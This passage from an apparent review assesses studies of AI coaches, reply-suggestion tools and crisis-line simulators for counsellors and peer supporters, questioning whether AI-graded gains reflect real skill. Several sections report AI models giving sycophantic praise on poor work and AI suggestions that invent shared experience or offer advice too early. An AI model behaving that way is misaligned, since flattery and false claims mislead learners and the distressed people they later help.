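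A bigger problem with this inference is that the researchers chose the conversations by their scores and did not compare coached participants with uncoached ones. Before any coaching, people who ask "what has been the hardest part?" are probably the ones who are listening, so the question is a good sign of empathy. Once a coach has recommended it to everybody, people who are not listening ask it too. Scores go up, but the question is no longer a good sign of empathy. A proxy measure can therefore stop being accurate once people train on it, and the only way to find out is to check it again on people who have trained.

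Some of the trial's evidence suggests that the problem is limited. Coached participants rarely repeated a whole phrase that the coach had recommended, doing so in 1.3% of conversations. GPT-4o also did not simply reward its own style. When the researchers had AI models take the helper's part, GPT-4o averaged 8.6 points and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 11.6, partly because GPT-4o gave more unsolicited advice, which its own coaching had discouraged. If the scores are misleading, the shared criteria are probably the cause.

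### Forty-three counsellors and one marker

The problem is worse in *Multi-dimensional Assessment and Explainable Feedback for Counselor Responses to Client Resistance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Resistance means that a client pushes back, for example by insisting that her mother is the whole problem. The researchers collected 3,836 real replies to resistant clients from Chinese text counselling. Human annotators rated whether each reply respected the client's autonomy, took her side, recognised her emotions and moved the conversation forward. (The paper calls the annotators licensed counsellors in one place and psychology students in another.) The researchers then fine-tuned a small Llama model to give the same ratings and explain them.

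To test the model, the researchers had 43 novice counsellors reply to ten resistant messages and then revise their replies. While revising, 22 of the counsellors could read the model's scores and explanations, and the other 21 received no feedback. The model then scored the revisions, and the counsellors who had read its feedback improved significantly more on all four dimensions.

The novices' improvement was to be expected, because they rewrote their answers using comments from the system that would mark them again. Participants in the larger trial, by contrast, had to respond to a new person with a new problem after the coaching ended. This experiment is useful evidence that novices can understand the feedback and act on it, but it doesn't show that they would handle the next resistant client any better.

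The model's ratings differed from the human ratings on 13% to 22% of replies, depending on the dimension. Such mistakes also matter more here than in an ordinary test, because a counsellor may revise a good reply that the model wrongly rated as weak. The score would then rise even though the reply was no better and possibly worse.

Several tests could separate a real gain from a gain in pleasing the marker:

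- **Blind human raters.** People who do not know who had the coach compare replies from both groups. They should judge how the replies would help, because giving them the coach's criteria would bring the same problem back.
- **Client ratings.** The recipient reports whether they felt understood and, better still, whether they felt better a week later.
- **A different scoring model.** This is cheap and would catch one model's quirks, but a new model with the same criteria will reward the same mistakes, and different models tend to err in similar ways anyway.

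Kumar and colleagues have published their data, so anyone with a modest budget could run the first of these tests on the 968 participants' conversations. That test would be worth running before a crisis line relies on the scores.

### Two trials with other outcome measures

Two randomised trials of longer training used other measures. In *Empathy training for counselling novices* (2025), 143 people spent five days doing exercises in a small program inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Researchers assigned them to practice, automated feedback, both or neither. The outcome measure was the Helpful Responses Questionnaire, on which people write replies to short statements by imaginary clients. The trained groups improved more than the untrained group. Researchers tested participants again two weeks later, but the abstract does not report whether the gain lasted. Self-efficacy did not change.

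Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Simulated Patients Integrated in Empathy Training*, compared AI practice with a standard empathy course, which is a harder test than comparing it with no training. They randomly assigned 66 university peer helpers to the course or to ten minutes a day, for five days, with a simulated distressed student and automatic empathy scores. The AI group did better on empathy, communication skills and self-efficacy, with effects that convert very roughly to d = 0.6, 1.1 and 0.8. The program's own empathy ratings also rose, although one of their three components, interpretation, did not improve reliably. Helpers who began with low empathy gained most, but some of that gain might have occurred without training, because people who score unusually low on one test tend to score higher on the next.

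Unlike the others, this project also tested helpers with people seeking support. Helpers from both groups each held a 30-minute text session with one such person, who then rated the helper's empathy, the relationship and their own state of mind. The abstract concludes that the training works but leaves out the results of these sessions, which matter more than the results it does give.

### Confidence and flattery

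*First, Do No Harm* (Xu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI supervisor that looks for remarks that sound caring but could harm a client, such as telling someone who hints at suicide that their family surely loves them. In training, the supervisor was rewarded when a weaker AI model got better at finding and naming such mistakes after reading the supervisor's explanations. This design is sensible because the reward depends partly on what the learner can do afterwards, not only on whether the supervisor had the right answer.

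The study with people measured self-rated confidence instead of using that test. Six graduate students in counselling psychology talked with a simulated client and rated their confidence in eight skills from 1 to 6. They then read the supervisor's feedback, reflected for five minutes and rated themselves again. Confidence rose on all eight skills. According to the abstract, this demonstrates that the help "transfers from simulation to real-world practice".

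The students' confidence ratings do not show that the feedback improved their counselling. They did no counselling between the two ratings, so they had no new performance on which to base the second. There was also no comparison group that read a textbook page or rested for five minutes instead. The paper does report gains in counselling skill, but only for an AI playing a novice. Some loss of confidence may also be healthier than a gain when a supervisor has just pointed out a mistake that could hurt a client. The researchers already had thousands of conversations with planted mistakes, so they could have asked the six students to find the mistakes in a few of them before and after the feedback.

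Confidence and skill also diverged in other trials. Among CARE's trainees, confidence rose in the group whose empathy scores fell. The WeChat program raised empathy scores but not confidence. Confidence is still worth measuring, because volunteers who have none may never take a call.

Feedback that is too kind could inflate confidence. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) define AI sycophancy as excessive or uncritical validation of what a user says or feels. They note that it usually happens in private, with no onlooker to show disapproval. The coach in the 968-person trial was instructed to be "kind and encouraging". Its instructions include a model answer to a user who keeps pressing advice on someone passed over for promotion. The answer opens by praising the user's genuine desire to help, but then explains the problem.

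The clearest evidence of flattery comes from computer science teaching. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared comments by teachers and three AI models on 3,041 student answers at a Spanish university. On answers that the teachers had marked 0 to 2 out of 10, the models included praise in 47% to 57% of their comments, and the teachers in 22.6%. The teachers pointed out a misunderstanding in 31.5% of their comments on these answers, and the models in only 5% to 7%. The models' marks were not consistently generous, and one model marked more strictly than the teachers. A learner who reads only the comments may therefore not realise how poor the answer was. The percentages are approximate because the researchers identified praise and mentions of misunderstandings by searching for typical words.

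AI feedback may be more flattering in counselling than in computing. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) measured how often models praise people more than their contribution deserves, and reports a rate of 41.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on moral reasoning but 0.3% on chemistry questions. A reply to a grieving person is more like the moral question, because there is no answer key to check the praise against. These studies did not test whether the praise makes counsellors overconfident.

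Human supervisors also flatter. The psychotherapy supervisors whose comments shaped CARE's feedback usually began with praise, and the Spanish teachers found something to praise in more than a fifth of the worst answers. Human experts also disagree with one another, and the kappas between the communication experts were modest. An AI coach with the same failings may well be worth having for a volunteer who would otherwise get no feedback.

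A human supervisor who wrote the criteria, taught them and then graded the results would deserve as much suspicion as an AI coach that did the same. The remedy would be to have somebody else do the grading, which is fairly easy with people because another supervisor will have different blind spots. Asking the same AI model to grade the work again, or giving its criteria to another model, provides much less of a second opinion.

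## Live reply suggestions for volunteer peer supporters

The AI coaches in the last two sections comment on what a helper has already said. Live suggestions arrive while the helper is still typing, and the helper can send them with a click. Researchers have tried such tools with peer supporters, who have often had the same problems as the people they help.

Peer supporters and clinicians have different ideas of good help. A clinician assesses risk, calms the client and steers the conversation towards the goals of treatment. Peer supporters do not diagnose or treat anyone. *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (Sim, Lee and Choo, 2025) describes how they listen, share selectively from their own experience and avoid telling people what to do. Their authority comes from having been in a similar position, so a sentence like "I went through that too" can be the most useful thing they say. The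 empathy coach in the 968-person trial would discourage it as talking about oneself.

In practice the two approaches overlap. Many peer programmes teach two methods that draw on professional practice. Psychological first aid is a basic method of supporting people in distress, and motivational interviewing uses open questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Also, not every peer supporter has the experience that the name implies. Sim and Choo (2026) interviewed 20 trained peer supporters in Singapore for *I'm Not Able to Be There for You*, and 13 of them described burnout, mental health problems or suicidal thoughts of their own. Others had come to the role through the troubles of family or friends.

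### HAILEY on TalkLife

TalkLife is an online platform where people post about their troubles and other members, mostly untrained, write back. In *Human–AI collaboration enables more empathic conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a tool called HAILEY to help these members as they type. Members who click on its offer of help see suggested sentences to add to their reply or use in place of their own. If a member drafts "Don't worry! I'm there for you" to someone stressed at work, HAILEY might suggest replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!"

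The suggestions came from a model based on GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of today's chatbots. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning. The model tried many edits and got a higher reward for those that made a reply more empathetic while keeping it fluent and relevant.

In 2021, the researchers randomly assigned 300 TalkLife users to write with HAILEY (139 people) or without it (161). Everyone first read a short lesson on empathy and then answered ten real posts from the platform. The researchers removed posts about suicide and self-harm. They never sent the replies to the people who had written the posts, so the trial measured what helpers wrote but not how recipients felt.

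A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 6 on whether it reacted with feeling, showed understanding and explored the other person's experience. Replies written with HAILEY averaged 1.77 and unaided replies 1.48, a small effect (d = 0.24). Other TalkLife users compared pairs of replies to the same post and found the HAILEY reply more empathetic 46.8% of the time, the unaided reply more empathetic 37.4% of the time, and no difference in the rest. The statistical tests treat the 3,000 replies as independent, although each person wrote ten. The results are therefore less certain than the published p-values suggest, though the gap in scores is probably still real.

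Beginners gained most. HAILEY raised scores by 33.7% among people who had never given peer support online, and by 12.5% among the rest.

The scores deserve some suspicion, because the researchers had trained the suggestion model to raise the same empathy score used in the trial. The supplement to the paper's 2022 preprint, by Sharma, Lin and colleagues, describes thirty extra participants who received no suggested wording but could check their empathy scores as they wrote. Their replies averaged 2.24, well above the HAILEY group, yet human raters preferred them less often (37.9% against 47.8%). These participants had apparently learned to write for the score. The group was small, but the result is direct evidence of a problem that the 968-person trial could not rule out.

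### Did people lean on it too much?

Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants did not rely too heavily on HAILEY. They sorted 116 of the 139 users by behaviour, leaving out 23 who fitted more than one pattern. About 16% asked for help on every post, 56% often, 6% once and 22% never. Most of those who asked inserted the suggestions directly, while 18.5% reworked the ideas in their own words and 16.9% used none. Only 2.6% asked for help on every post and always used the suggestions.

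These figures show how often people used the tool, not whether they could tell when it was wrong. To measure automation bias, the researchers would have had to plant bad suggestions and count how many people accepted them. About 70% of users said they felt more confident at the end, but the researchers did not ask anyone to write without HAILEY afterwards, so the trial can't show whether users had learned anything or had just used the tool's better sentences. The instructions also strongly recommended always checking the suggestions, so the usage figures are a poor guide to what people would do without that advice.

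People who never asked for help had the lowest scores, averaging 1.13. The researchers suggest that asking could have helped them. But they also scored lower than the group that had no AI (1.48), so they would probably have made less effort anyway.

For peer support, the most troubling complaint came from a participant who wrote that the feedback would "consistently assume I've been through the same thing". One possible insertion for the stressed worker was "I know how difficult things can be at work". A supporter who has never had a stressful job and clicks on that sentence claims an experience they lack, and shared experience is the reason the recipient trusts them. The classifier could not detect this because it had no information about the writer beyond the reply.

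Koko, another peer support service, tested AI drafts on real recipients. For a few days, its users could edit, send or reject replies written by GPT-3. According to Gizmodo, the test covered 30,000 AI-assisted messages before the company stopped it because it "felt kind of sterile". Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice* reports that the founder, Rob Morris, said recipients rated these messages significantly higher, but that "it didn't work" once people learned of the AI's part. This is hard to reconcile with Koko's *Can harnessing AI help improve well-being*, which says that every assisted message told the recipient that Koko Bot had helped. If so, recipients knew about the AI when they gave the higher ratings. Helpers also chose when to use the AI, so the assisted messages may have differed from the others in ways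 besides the AI's involvement.

### Twelve supporters and a simulated client

The Singapore study by Sim and colleagues, accepted for the 2026 conference on computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), tested live suggestions with newer technology. Twelve trained peer supporters, whose experience ranged from one year to more than ten, each chatted by text for about half an hour with a client played by GPT-4o. The client worried about things such as school, loneliness and the future. After each of the client's messages, GPT-4o also offered the supporter three possible replies.

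| Kind of suggestion | Purpose | Example for a student who feels stuck | Times used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivational interviewing | Get the client to reflect and say more | Asks what exactly is causing the anxiety | 13 |
| Empathetic response | Show that the feelings make sense | Says that feeling overwhelmed is understandable | 16 |
| Emotional or informational support | Reassure or guide | "You're not alone in these feelings. Let's work through them together." | 16 |

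Nine of the 12 supporters used the suggestions, with an average adoption rate of 29.1%. They mostly changed the suggestions before sending them. Supporters edited a suggestion in 21 replies, blended several in nine and copied one unchanged in six. Some turned to the AI when they didn't know what to say, and one thought some suggestions were better than what they would have typed.

Others resisted the suggestions. Four felt they did not fit the conversation, and three found them generic or "textbook". One supporter, who used AI often in daily life, avoided them and worried that telling a client "I'm here for you, you are not alone" too early could make the client dependent. Three said the suggestions often arrived too late, sometimes after they had already written a reply.

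Graphs next to the chat tracked the client's positivity, agitation and strongest basic emotion. Half the supporters hardly used the graphs because they could not interpret them or did not think they were relevant. Two used the agitation graph to decide when to wrap up. One of those two chats was among the shortest, and the professional who reviewed it thought it had moved too fast. The graph may not have caused this, but relying on such a display could lead a supporter to end a conversation early.

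Six mental health professionals (a clinical psychologist, a medical social worker and four counsellors) then watched two recordings each. They praised much of what they saw, including paraphrasing and brief personal remarks that kept attention on the client, but also saw supporters miss signs of distress. When one client spoke of wanting to "escape from all these", the supporter moved towards solutions without properly exploring what that meant. Another supporter may have mistaken a client's agreement for progress when the client was only being polite. A third told a client with little energy, "I am just like you too", and described talking to people about their own worries. The reviewer felt this missed a chance to go deeper.

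Supporters often gave advice before they had understood the problem, in both short and long chats, and they seem not to have noticed. Sim and colleagues report that the supporters tried to avoid giving advice, and one said they wanted the client to feel "like they are in it together". A reviewer thought that this supporter's chat resembled coaching.

### Which faults came from the AI?

Some faults were clearly the supporters' own, because they ignored better suggestions on the screen. One tried to distract the client with talk of leaves turning yellow, sent long messages full of advice and closed with "Peace be with you". The reviewer found the tone so scripted that they wondered whether an AI was writing, but noted that the supporter had ignored more suitable suggestions from the actual AI. The supporter who feared making clients dependent asked two questions at once and let small talk run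 for more than ten minutes. In that chat and one other, the reviewer judged the suggestions sound and at times closer to good counselling than what the supporter wrote.

Reviewers said the AI's reassuring suggestions tended to offer solutions before acknowledging how the client felt. Supporters made the same mistake in less polished words, so a novice who trusted these suggestions would get more practice at giving advice too soon. In one chat, the suggestions stayed the same for several turns while the conversation moved on. One suggestion described the client's trouble as "part of growing", which could make a client feel that the trouble didn't matter.

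The simulated client makes it harder to separate the two. Reviewers found it too polite and too easy to calm. One noted that it accepted the first suggestion with little resistance, and another objected that a real client would not become "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. Early advice appears to work with a client like this. (CARE's patients had the opposite flaw, since they doubted advice and did not reward empathy.) In the graphs, a reviewer also saw the client's mood improve after replies that should have annoyed it. The program calculated the emotions from what each GPT-4o message was intended to convey, so the graphs could be no more realistic than the client.

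All 12 supporters saw the suggestions, so nobody knows how much advice they would have given without them. A comparison group without suggestions would have helped answer this, as would human actors playing the clients.

A study this small can show that a problem exists, but not how common it is. One trained supporter moving past a wish to escape is enough to justify checking how others respond. Nine of 12 supporters used the suggestions, but even that result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 43% to 95%. Chats with more AI use seemed more natural to the reviewers (a correlation of 0.44) but scored lower for fit with psychological first aid (−0.33). With only 12 chats, both correlations could easily be chance, as could any weaker than about 0.58. Only one professional reviewed each chat, and a second might have objected to different things.

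### Whose standard should the AI teach?

The professionals base their case on safety. If an AI learns from peer supporters who miss signs of danger, it will teach others to miss them too, and missing a suicidal client is far worse than sounding a little clinical. The reviewers wanted the AI to offer empathy before solutions, and supporters to learn how to reject a suggestion.

However, Sim and colleagues warn against treating the reviewers' judgement as the correct answer. All six were chosen for their training in mental health care, not for expertise in peer support, though two also volunteered as peer supporters. The therapies that shape such training come largely from Western psychology and favour talking openly about feelings. In Singapore, where many people value restraint, a short practical question may be a better way to show care. The reviewers themselves accepted informal reassurance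 and some self-disclosure as suitable for a peer.

For *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services*, Peng, Raman and colleagues (2026) held workshops with 16 peer specialists in New Jersey and 10 people who use their services, all from one organisation run by people with experience of mental illness or addiction. Participants discussed comic strips about an AI that would recommend plans and services during peer sessions. They feared that the AI would talk about patients, compliance and treatment rather than the choice and recovery that peers talk about, and that it would treat survival strategies as symptoms. One warned that even the term "suicidal ideation" could upset people and drive them away.

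They also dispute that professional standards are the safe ones. One specialist said that some chat systems call the police automatically to avoid liability, which can endanger the person asking for help. This specialist would first ask whether the person is safe, then find out how serious the danger is before trying to solve anything. That is close to what the Singapore reviewers wanted, and the disagreement is mainly about what should happen next and who decides.

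To keep the AI on their side of that line, the specialists want it to learn from real peer conversations and from instructions written by experienced peers. They also want peers and service users to test it before launch and audit it regularly afterwards. Peng and colleagues call this "lived-experience-in-the-loop", because a human check is of limited use if the reviewer has the wrong kind of knowledge. Better wording would not address another fear some participants had, that new peers would learn to operate the software instead of learning to draw on their own lives.

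The same organisation has tried part of this. *PeerCoPilot* (Mo, Raman and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that draws on more than 1,300 local resources vetted by the organisation's peer workers. In a small comparison, peers had verified 92% of the resources it recommended, against 48% for an ordinary GPT-4 model. But experts rated the ordinary model's housing recommendations higher (4.4 against 3.7 out of 5), because the vetted list had few housing entries. Peer control made the tool more trustworthy only where peers had added enough resources. GPT-4 still writes the goals and follow-up questions, so peers have vetted the tool's facts more thoroughly than the way it helps people.

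The Peng workshops also have limits. Participants had no AI to try, and the organisation had already decided to explore using one, which made it harder for people who preferred no AI to say so. Their views are good evidence of what would make peers reject a tool, but they don't show much about how well a peer-trained tool would work.

Early advice breaks the rules of both peer support and counselling, so there is little to dispute. Peers have a better claim than professionals to set the standard for self-disclosure, provided that the AI never invents their experiences. A service would be unwise to rely on either group alone to set the standard for handling signs of danger, because professionals are trained to recognise risk, while peers may know better which responses frighten people away. Sim and Choo point out that the volunteer still has to catch the software's mistakes, whichever standard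 it follows.

Neither group's approval shows that a suggestion helps the recipient. In the earlier work by Kumar and colleagues on judging empathy, communication experts' ratings barely agreed with those of the people receiving support. Peers' ratings may agree more closely, but none of these studies tested that. Recipients could settle part of the argument by rating replies from a clinician-trained model and a peer-trained one without knowing which was which.

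## Training simulators on suicide crisis lines

When the supporter in Singapore moved past a client's wish to "escape from all these", GPT-4o was playing the client. Crisis-line responders hear such hints from real people and usually have only one conversation in which to notice them. Since 2021, some have practised first with an AI that plays the caller.

### From the Trevor Project to the Veterans Crisis Line

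The Trevor Project, an American charity that runs crisis services for LGBTQ young people, launched its Crisis Contact Simulator in March 2021. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave $2.7 million to support the charity's AI work, and nearly 30 Google employees helped with it. According to Google's *How AI helps volunteers support LGBTQ youth in crisis*, nearly 70% of the charity's digital counsellors volunteered on nights and weekends, so they needed a way to practise outside office hours. The simulator let them exchange messages with "Riley", an anxious, depressed teenager from North Carolina who was struggling to come out as genderqueer.

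The developers drew on transcripts of thousands of role-plays between trainers and volunteers. Riley therefore imitates, at least in part, how those trainers played a distressed teenager, and any habit they had in that role could reach every trainee.

Staff talked to the simulator and rated whether it was sensible, specific and authentic, and whether it achieved the lesson's aim. The last rating matters most because, as with CARE's patients, sounding real is not enough. Google describes this rubric but gives no scores.

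In December, The Trevor Project (2021) added "Drew", a simulated Californian in their early 20s who faces harassment, and announced that more than 1,000 counsellors had trained with the simulator. Trainees did their first two role-plays with it and later ones with staff, so a person still saw them practise. The announcement has no information on whether they became better counsellors than earlier trainees.

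In September 2022, two of the charity's former executives, Sam Dorison and John Callery, launched ReflexAI to sell such simulators (ReflexAI, 2022). In Hepburn's podcast interview *Can AI Train Crisis Counselors?*, Dorison says the company works with more than 20 centres on the 988 line, over a tenth of the network. The line has received 23.3 million contacts since July 2022, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026), so a fault common to these centres could affect many callers. However, ReflexAI adapts its personas to each centre, which should make some faults less widespread.

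ReflexAI's biggest partners include the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs the Veterans Crisis Line. New responders there go through about 16 simulations. Mission Daybreak's *ReflexAI*, a page from the department's suicide-prevention competition, dates the first use with a whole cohort of trainees to May 2024. In earlier pilots, the line's leaders and trainers rated the tools highly for realism and effect on skills. These ratings come from people who know the work well, but they don't measure how trainees later handled calls.

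### Asking about suicide

ReflexAI's personas differ in age, background, risk of suicide and willingness to talk. Some of the hardest resemble the grumpy old man in the film *Up* and answer every friendly question by saying they are fine. Others are worried about someone else, such as a friend or child, so the trainee has to assess a person who isn't on the line.

The most important skill is asking directly about suicide. Dorison's example of a good question first acknowledges that the caller has been struggling, then asks, "Are you thinking about killing yourself?" His bad example begins "You wouldn't think about" and ends with "right?" A caller who hears the second question knows which answer the responder hopes for, and may give it.

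Many people avoid asking about suicide because they fear planting the idea. Dorison says that research has found no such effect, and that asking often makes people open up. In Hepburn's *Flight Simulators for Mental Health*, Dorison recalls that the Trevor Project's trainees became more comfortable asking after practising with the simulator. This is a founder's impression, but it is plausible, since trainees have already practised saying the words before they say them to a suicidal person.

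A simulator can also teach the wrong lesson about when to ask. *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training* (Haber, Levi-Belz and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate tool that the researchers built with GPT-4o. It plays Ido, a 29-year-old colleague in distress after a traumatic event. They instructed it not to reveal suicidal thoughts before the tenth turn of the conversation, however well the trainee asks. Trainees who keep going may learn that an early denial isn't final, which is true and useful. But they may also learn that a kind, direct question in the fourth message doesn't work, and wait longer to ask the next person.

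### Scoring every call

ReflexAI also sells software that scores real calls. Human reviewers at 988 centres check about 3% of contacts, according to Dorison, while the software checks all of them. It grades how closely a responder followed the centre's protocol, including how they worded the question about suicide.

The extra coverage could make repeated failures much easier to spot. At one centre that uses the software, 174 counsellors handled 41,993 contacts, or about 241 each, so a 3% review would cover about seven per counsellor. If a counsellor fails to ask properly in one contact out of 20, the chance that seven reviewed contacts include at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. All 241 contacts would include about 12 failures, enough for a trainer to see a pattern.

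However, this only works if the software detects a failure. Haber and colleagues compared their own tool's scores with those of three trained raters on 54 practice conversations. The AI's scores correlated well with the raters' average (0.72) but were 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale. The correlation doesn't reflect this gap, because adding a point to every score leaves it unchanged. If a service used such scores to decide who was ready for real callers, it would pass some people whom experts would hold back.

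The AI may also have scored men more generously than women. Its scores were about 1.5 points higher than the human raters' for men and about 0.8 points higher for women. The researchers found no significant gender differences in the AI's scores or the human scores when they looked at each separately, but this doesn't test whether the gap between the two was larger for men.

ReflexAI's scorer is a different system and may be more accurate. A centre could check by having experienced staff score a random sample of calls without seeing the software's grades. The sample should include calls with top grades, since a missed danger is most likely to go unnoticed in those.

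Strict scoring could also penalize counselors for good judgement. Schoenherr (2026), in *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment*, reports on interviews with 28 crisis-line workers in Missouri. Counselors sometimes exceeded recommended call limits or adapted safety plans because the standard measures didn't fit the caller. If software graded every call, each departure could count against them unless a supervisor looked at the reason.

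### The vendor's study

The main evidence for ReflexAI's simulations is the company's own 2025 research brief, *Increased Practice Simulations and Feedback Results in Stronger 988 Counselor Performance*. It covers the 174 counsellors mentioned above, who work for Volunteers of America Western Washington, a 988 centre. Of these, 51 had completed at least eight simulations, 32 four to seven, and 91 three or fewer.

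The heaviest users earned the top grade in 17% more contacts overall than the group that did little or no practice, with 18% more for suicide risk screening and 16% more for empathy. Moderate users outperformed the same group by only 5%, 2% and 5% on these measures.

The study's one real strength is that it looks at work with actual callers, whereas most of the trials in earlier sections used only simulated patients or unsent replies. But the counsellors were not randomly assigned to different amounts of practice, so those who did more may have been better anyway. Conscientious people tend to do optional exercises and to follow protocols. Counsellors who stay longer have time for more simulations and gain more experience with callers. Those on quiet shifts may have more time to practise and may also get different callers. The study could also understate the benefit of practice, if supervisors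 sent struggling counsellors back for more.

The jump in risk screening, from 2% for moderate users to 18% for heavy users, may mean that the benefit appears only after about eight sessions, or that people who complete eight sessions are unusual. Adjusting for experience, shift or earlier performance would help to separate these explanations, but the brief does not do so.

The size of the benefit is also unclear, because the brief gives no starting rates and "17% more" could be a relative increase or an increase in percentage points. If the low-practice group earned the top grade in half of its contacts, the other group's rate could be 58.5% or 67%. The brief also describes the improvement as significant without reporting a statistical test. The 41,993 contacts make the study look larger than it is, because it compares 51 people with 91 people.

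As in the empathy trials, heavy users may have learned only the phrasing that earns high scores, because ReflexAI's own models graded the calls. The brief doesn't report how often those grades matched human reviewers' grades.

In the podcast, Dorison says that people who did eight or more simulations were more effective at completing risk assessments "18% of the time". The brief can't prove that the simulations caused this improvement, though listeners could easily conclude that they did. ReflexAI also advertises "90%+ confidence after simulation-based training", which is a measure of self-efficacy rather than skill.

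There appears to be no published independent evaluation of the Trevor Project's simulator or ReflexAI's, and no published study of what happened to callers whose responders had trained with them. Research on similar tools is at an early stage. In *Use of a Conversational Agent for Training Mental Health Professionals*, Nobile, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot to test whether practising suicide safety plans with an AI was feasible and acceptable. In *Exploring Applications of AI in the Crisis Line Sector*, Crawford, Earle and colleagues (2026) are sorting through 3,380 records to find out how crisis lines use AI, and expect results by winter 2027.

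A 988 centre could cheaply run a much better test by randomly assigning half of its new recruits to eight simulations and the other half to the same number of hours of ordinary practice. Raters who don't know which training each recruit received would then score the recruits' first real calls.

### What human monitors find

GAO's *Veterans Crisis Line* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes how the line trains and checks its staff. New responders take classes and then handle live calls while experienced colleagues observe. Afterwards, "silent monitors" listen to a sample of contacts and mark them against 48 standards. The line aims to review 80% of responders at least once every two weeks.

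| Standard | Contacts that failed, 2023 | Contacts that failed, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Explores suicidal plan and intent | 20.0% | 18.9% |
| Handles a contact about someone else | 16.4% | 15.6% |
| Explores past suicidal behaviour and current access to means | 14.9% | 12.3% |
| Asks directly about suicide | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| Shows empathy or concern | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Asks open questions | 0.7% | 0.8% |

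The figures cover fiscal years ending in September and leave out contacts where a standard didn't apply. Monitors fail a responder who asks about suicide in the negative, much as Dorison recommends.

Responders nearly always ask the first question. They are far more likely to fail at what comes next, when they need to find out whether the person has a plan and intends to act on it. A simulation that ends soon after the caller admits to suicidal thoughts would therefore stop just before the hard part. Empathy and open questions, which most of the AI trials in earlier sections measured, are among the standards that responders fail least. (A pass may be a low bar, since it shows only that the responder did enough.)

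GAO's report does not mention AI training. The first full cohort to use ReflexAI's simulations began only in May 2024, so these figures can't show whether the simulations help, and the simulations can't be blamed for the failures.

After monitors had marked about 20% of contacts as failures, the line also sent responders written tips and example questions on plan and intent in September 2023. The failure rate over the next 12 months was 18.9%. Officials told GAO they were still working out how to judge whether such tips were effective. The small change is a reason to try repeated practice on this skill, with an AI or a colleague.

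Some of the problems GAO found would remain even if every responder asked perfect questions. From March 2024, when no specialist was free, the line sent callers with complex needs, such as frequent or abusive callers, straight to ordinary responders, 84% of whom lacked the specialist training. Chat responders often handle two people at once while writing notes on both, and 43% of those surveyed said their workload could make it hard to attend fully to people's needs and safety. Trainees don't practise handling that workload when they talk to one simulated caller at a time.

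### Learning when a conversation goes wrong

Monitors can see whether a responder asked a question, but not whether the responder is getting better at difficult moments. *Adapting from Downturns* (Nguyen, Olson and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this in real conversations. Researchers from Cornell University and Crisis Text Line, a text-message service staffed by volunteers, analysed more than 1.5 million conversations from 2015 to 2020. The study was not about AI training. Its counsellors had standard training and then learned mostly from experience.

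The service assigns people to counsellors at random, so easier cases are unlikely to explain a counsellor's better results. This is a great advantage over the ReflexAI brief. A language model rated how each conversation ended, from 1 (the person withdrew) to 5 (the person felt supported and calmer). The researchers compared the first 50 and latest 50 conversations of each counsellor who had held at least 125.

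Average ratings improved, but 36% of counsellors did not improve, so experience alone evidently doesn't make every counsellor better. Some of the 36% were probably unlucky, since the ratings are noisy. When the researchers compared two sets of 25 early conversations by the same counsellor, the average ratings correlated at only 0.45.

To find the moments that counsellors struggled with, the researchers used a second model that estimates, after each message, the probability that the person will abruptly leave. They measured the change around each reply:

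change = probability after the person's next message − probability just before the counsellor's reply

In each conversation that ended badly, the reply with the largest rise in the probability (0.35 if it goes from 0.30 to 0.65) marks the "downturn". The program then looks for a later conversation in which the same counsellor received a similar message, and another model summarises how the counsellor's replies have changed.

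One example comes from a counsellor whose results improved. When someone said they had been wanting to die for a week, the counsellor called them brave and asked for their first name. Later, when another person said much the same, the counsellor offered support and asked what had happened recently.

The researchers also tried to predict from each counsellor's first 50 conversations who would improve. They used only the quarter of counsellors who improved most and the quarter who improved least, matched so that both groups started at a similar level. Guessing would be right half the time. Their method was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for the best model that read the transcripts directly. Using only what counsellors wrote at downturns, without comparing it with later replies, gave 60.3%, or about five fewer correct predictions among the roughly 300 counsellors in the test. Nguyen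 and colleagues rightly say the method isn't ready for decisions about training.

It may be more useful for testing simulators. A service could randomly assign volunteers to extra AI practice, then see whether they handle downturns better in real conversations over the following months. That would test both whether the training carries over to real conversations and whether its effects last, which the simulator studies so far have not done.

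However, this measure needs a safeguard, because the model that rated the endings was given only the last six turns. Its ratings couldn't account for whether the counsellor had asked about a suicide plan earlier. In the published examples, one counsellor who improved had begun "prioritizing reassurance and encouragement over detailed questioning", while one who didn't improve had become more direct and inquisitive. These are only examples, and cold questioning may well drive people away. But an AI coach that learned from endings alone could teach volunteers to comfort people without finding out how much danger they are in.

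### The errors that are hardest to see

Reassuring a suicidal caller without asking questions is dangerous because the call can feel like a success to everyone involved. If the responder says that things will get better, the caller may thank them and hang up, still with a suicide plan that the responder never asked about. The responder then has no reason to change their approach, and the call might score well on a satisfaction survey.

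A missed risk question is easier to find, but only if somebody reviews the call, because callers rarely know what the responder should have asked. The responder may not know either if the simulator accepted a vague question during training, such as "Do you feel safe?"

Unrepresentative simulated callers could cause both mistakes. Trainees know that a crisis simulation is probably about suicide, and a persona that hints at it early makes it easy to ask about. If most simulated callers sound sad and admit to suicidal thoughts when asked, trainees may overlook someone who is angry, joking or calling about a practical problem. Adding more personas won't help much if they all reveal their distress in the same way. The Department of Veterans Affairs (2024) reports that ReflexAI consulted more than 500 veterans while refining its software, which should help. Developers could also compare the personas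 with recordings of real calls in which responders missed the caller's suicide risk.

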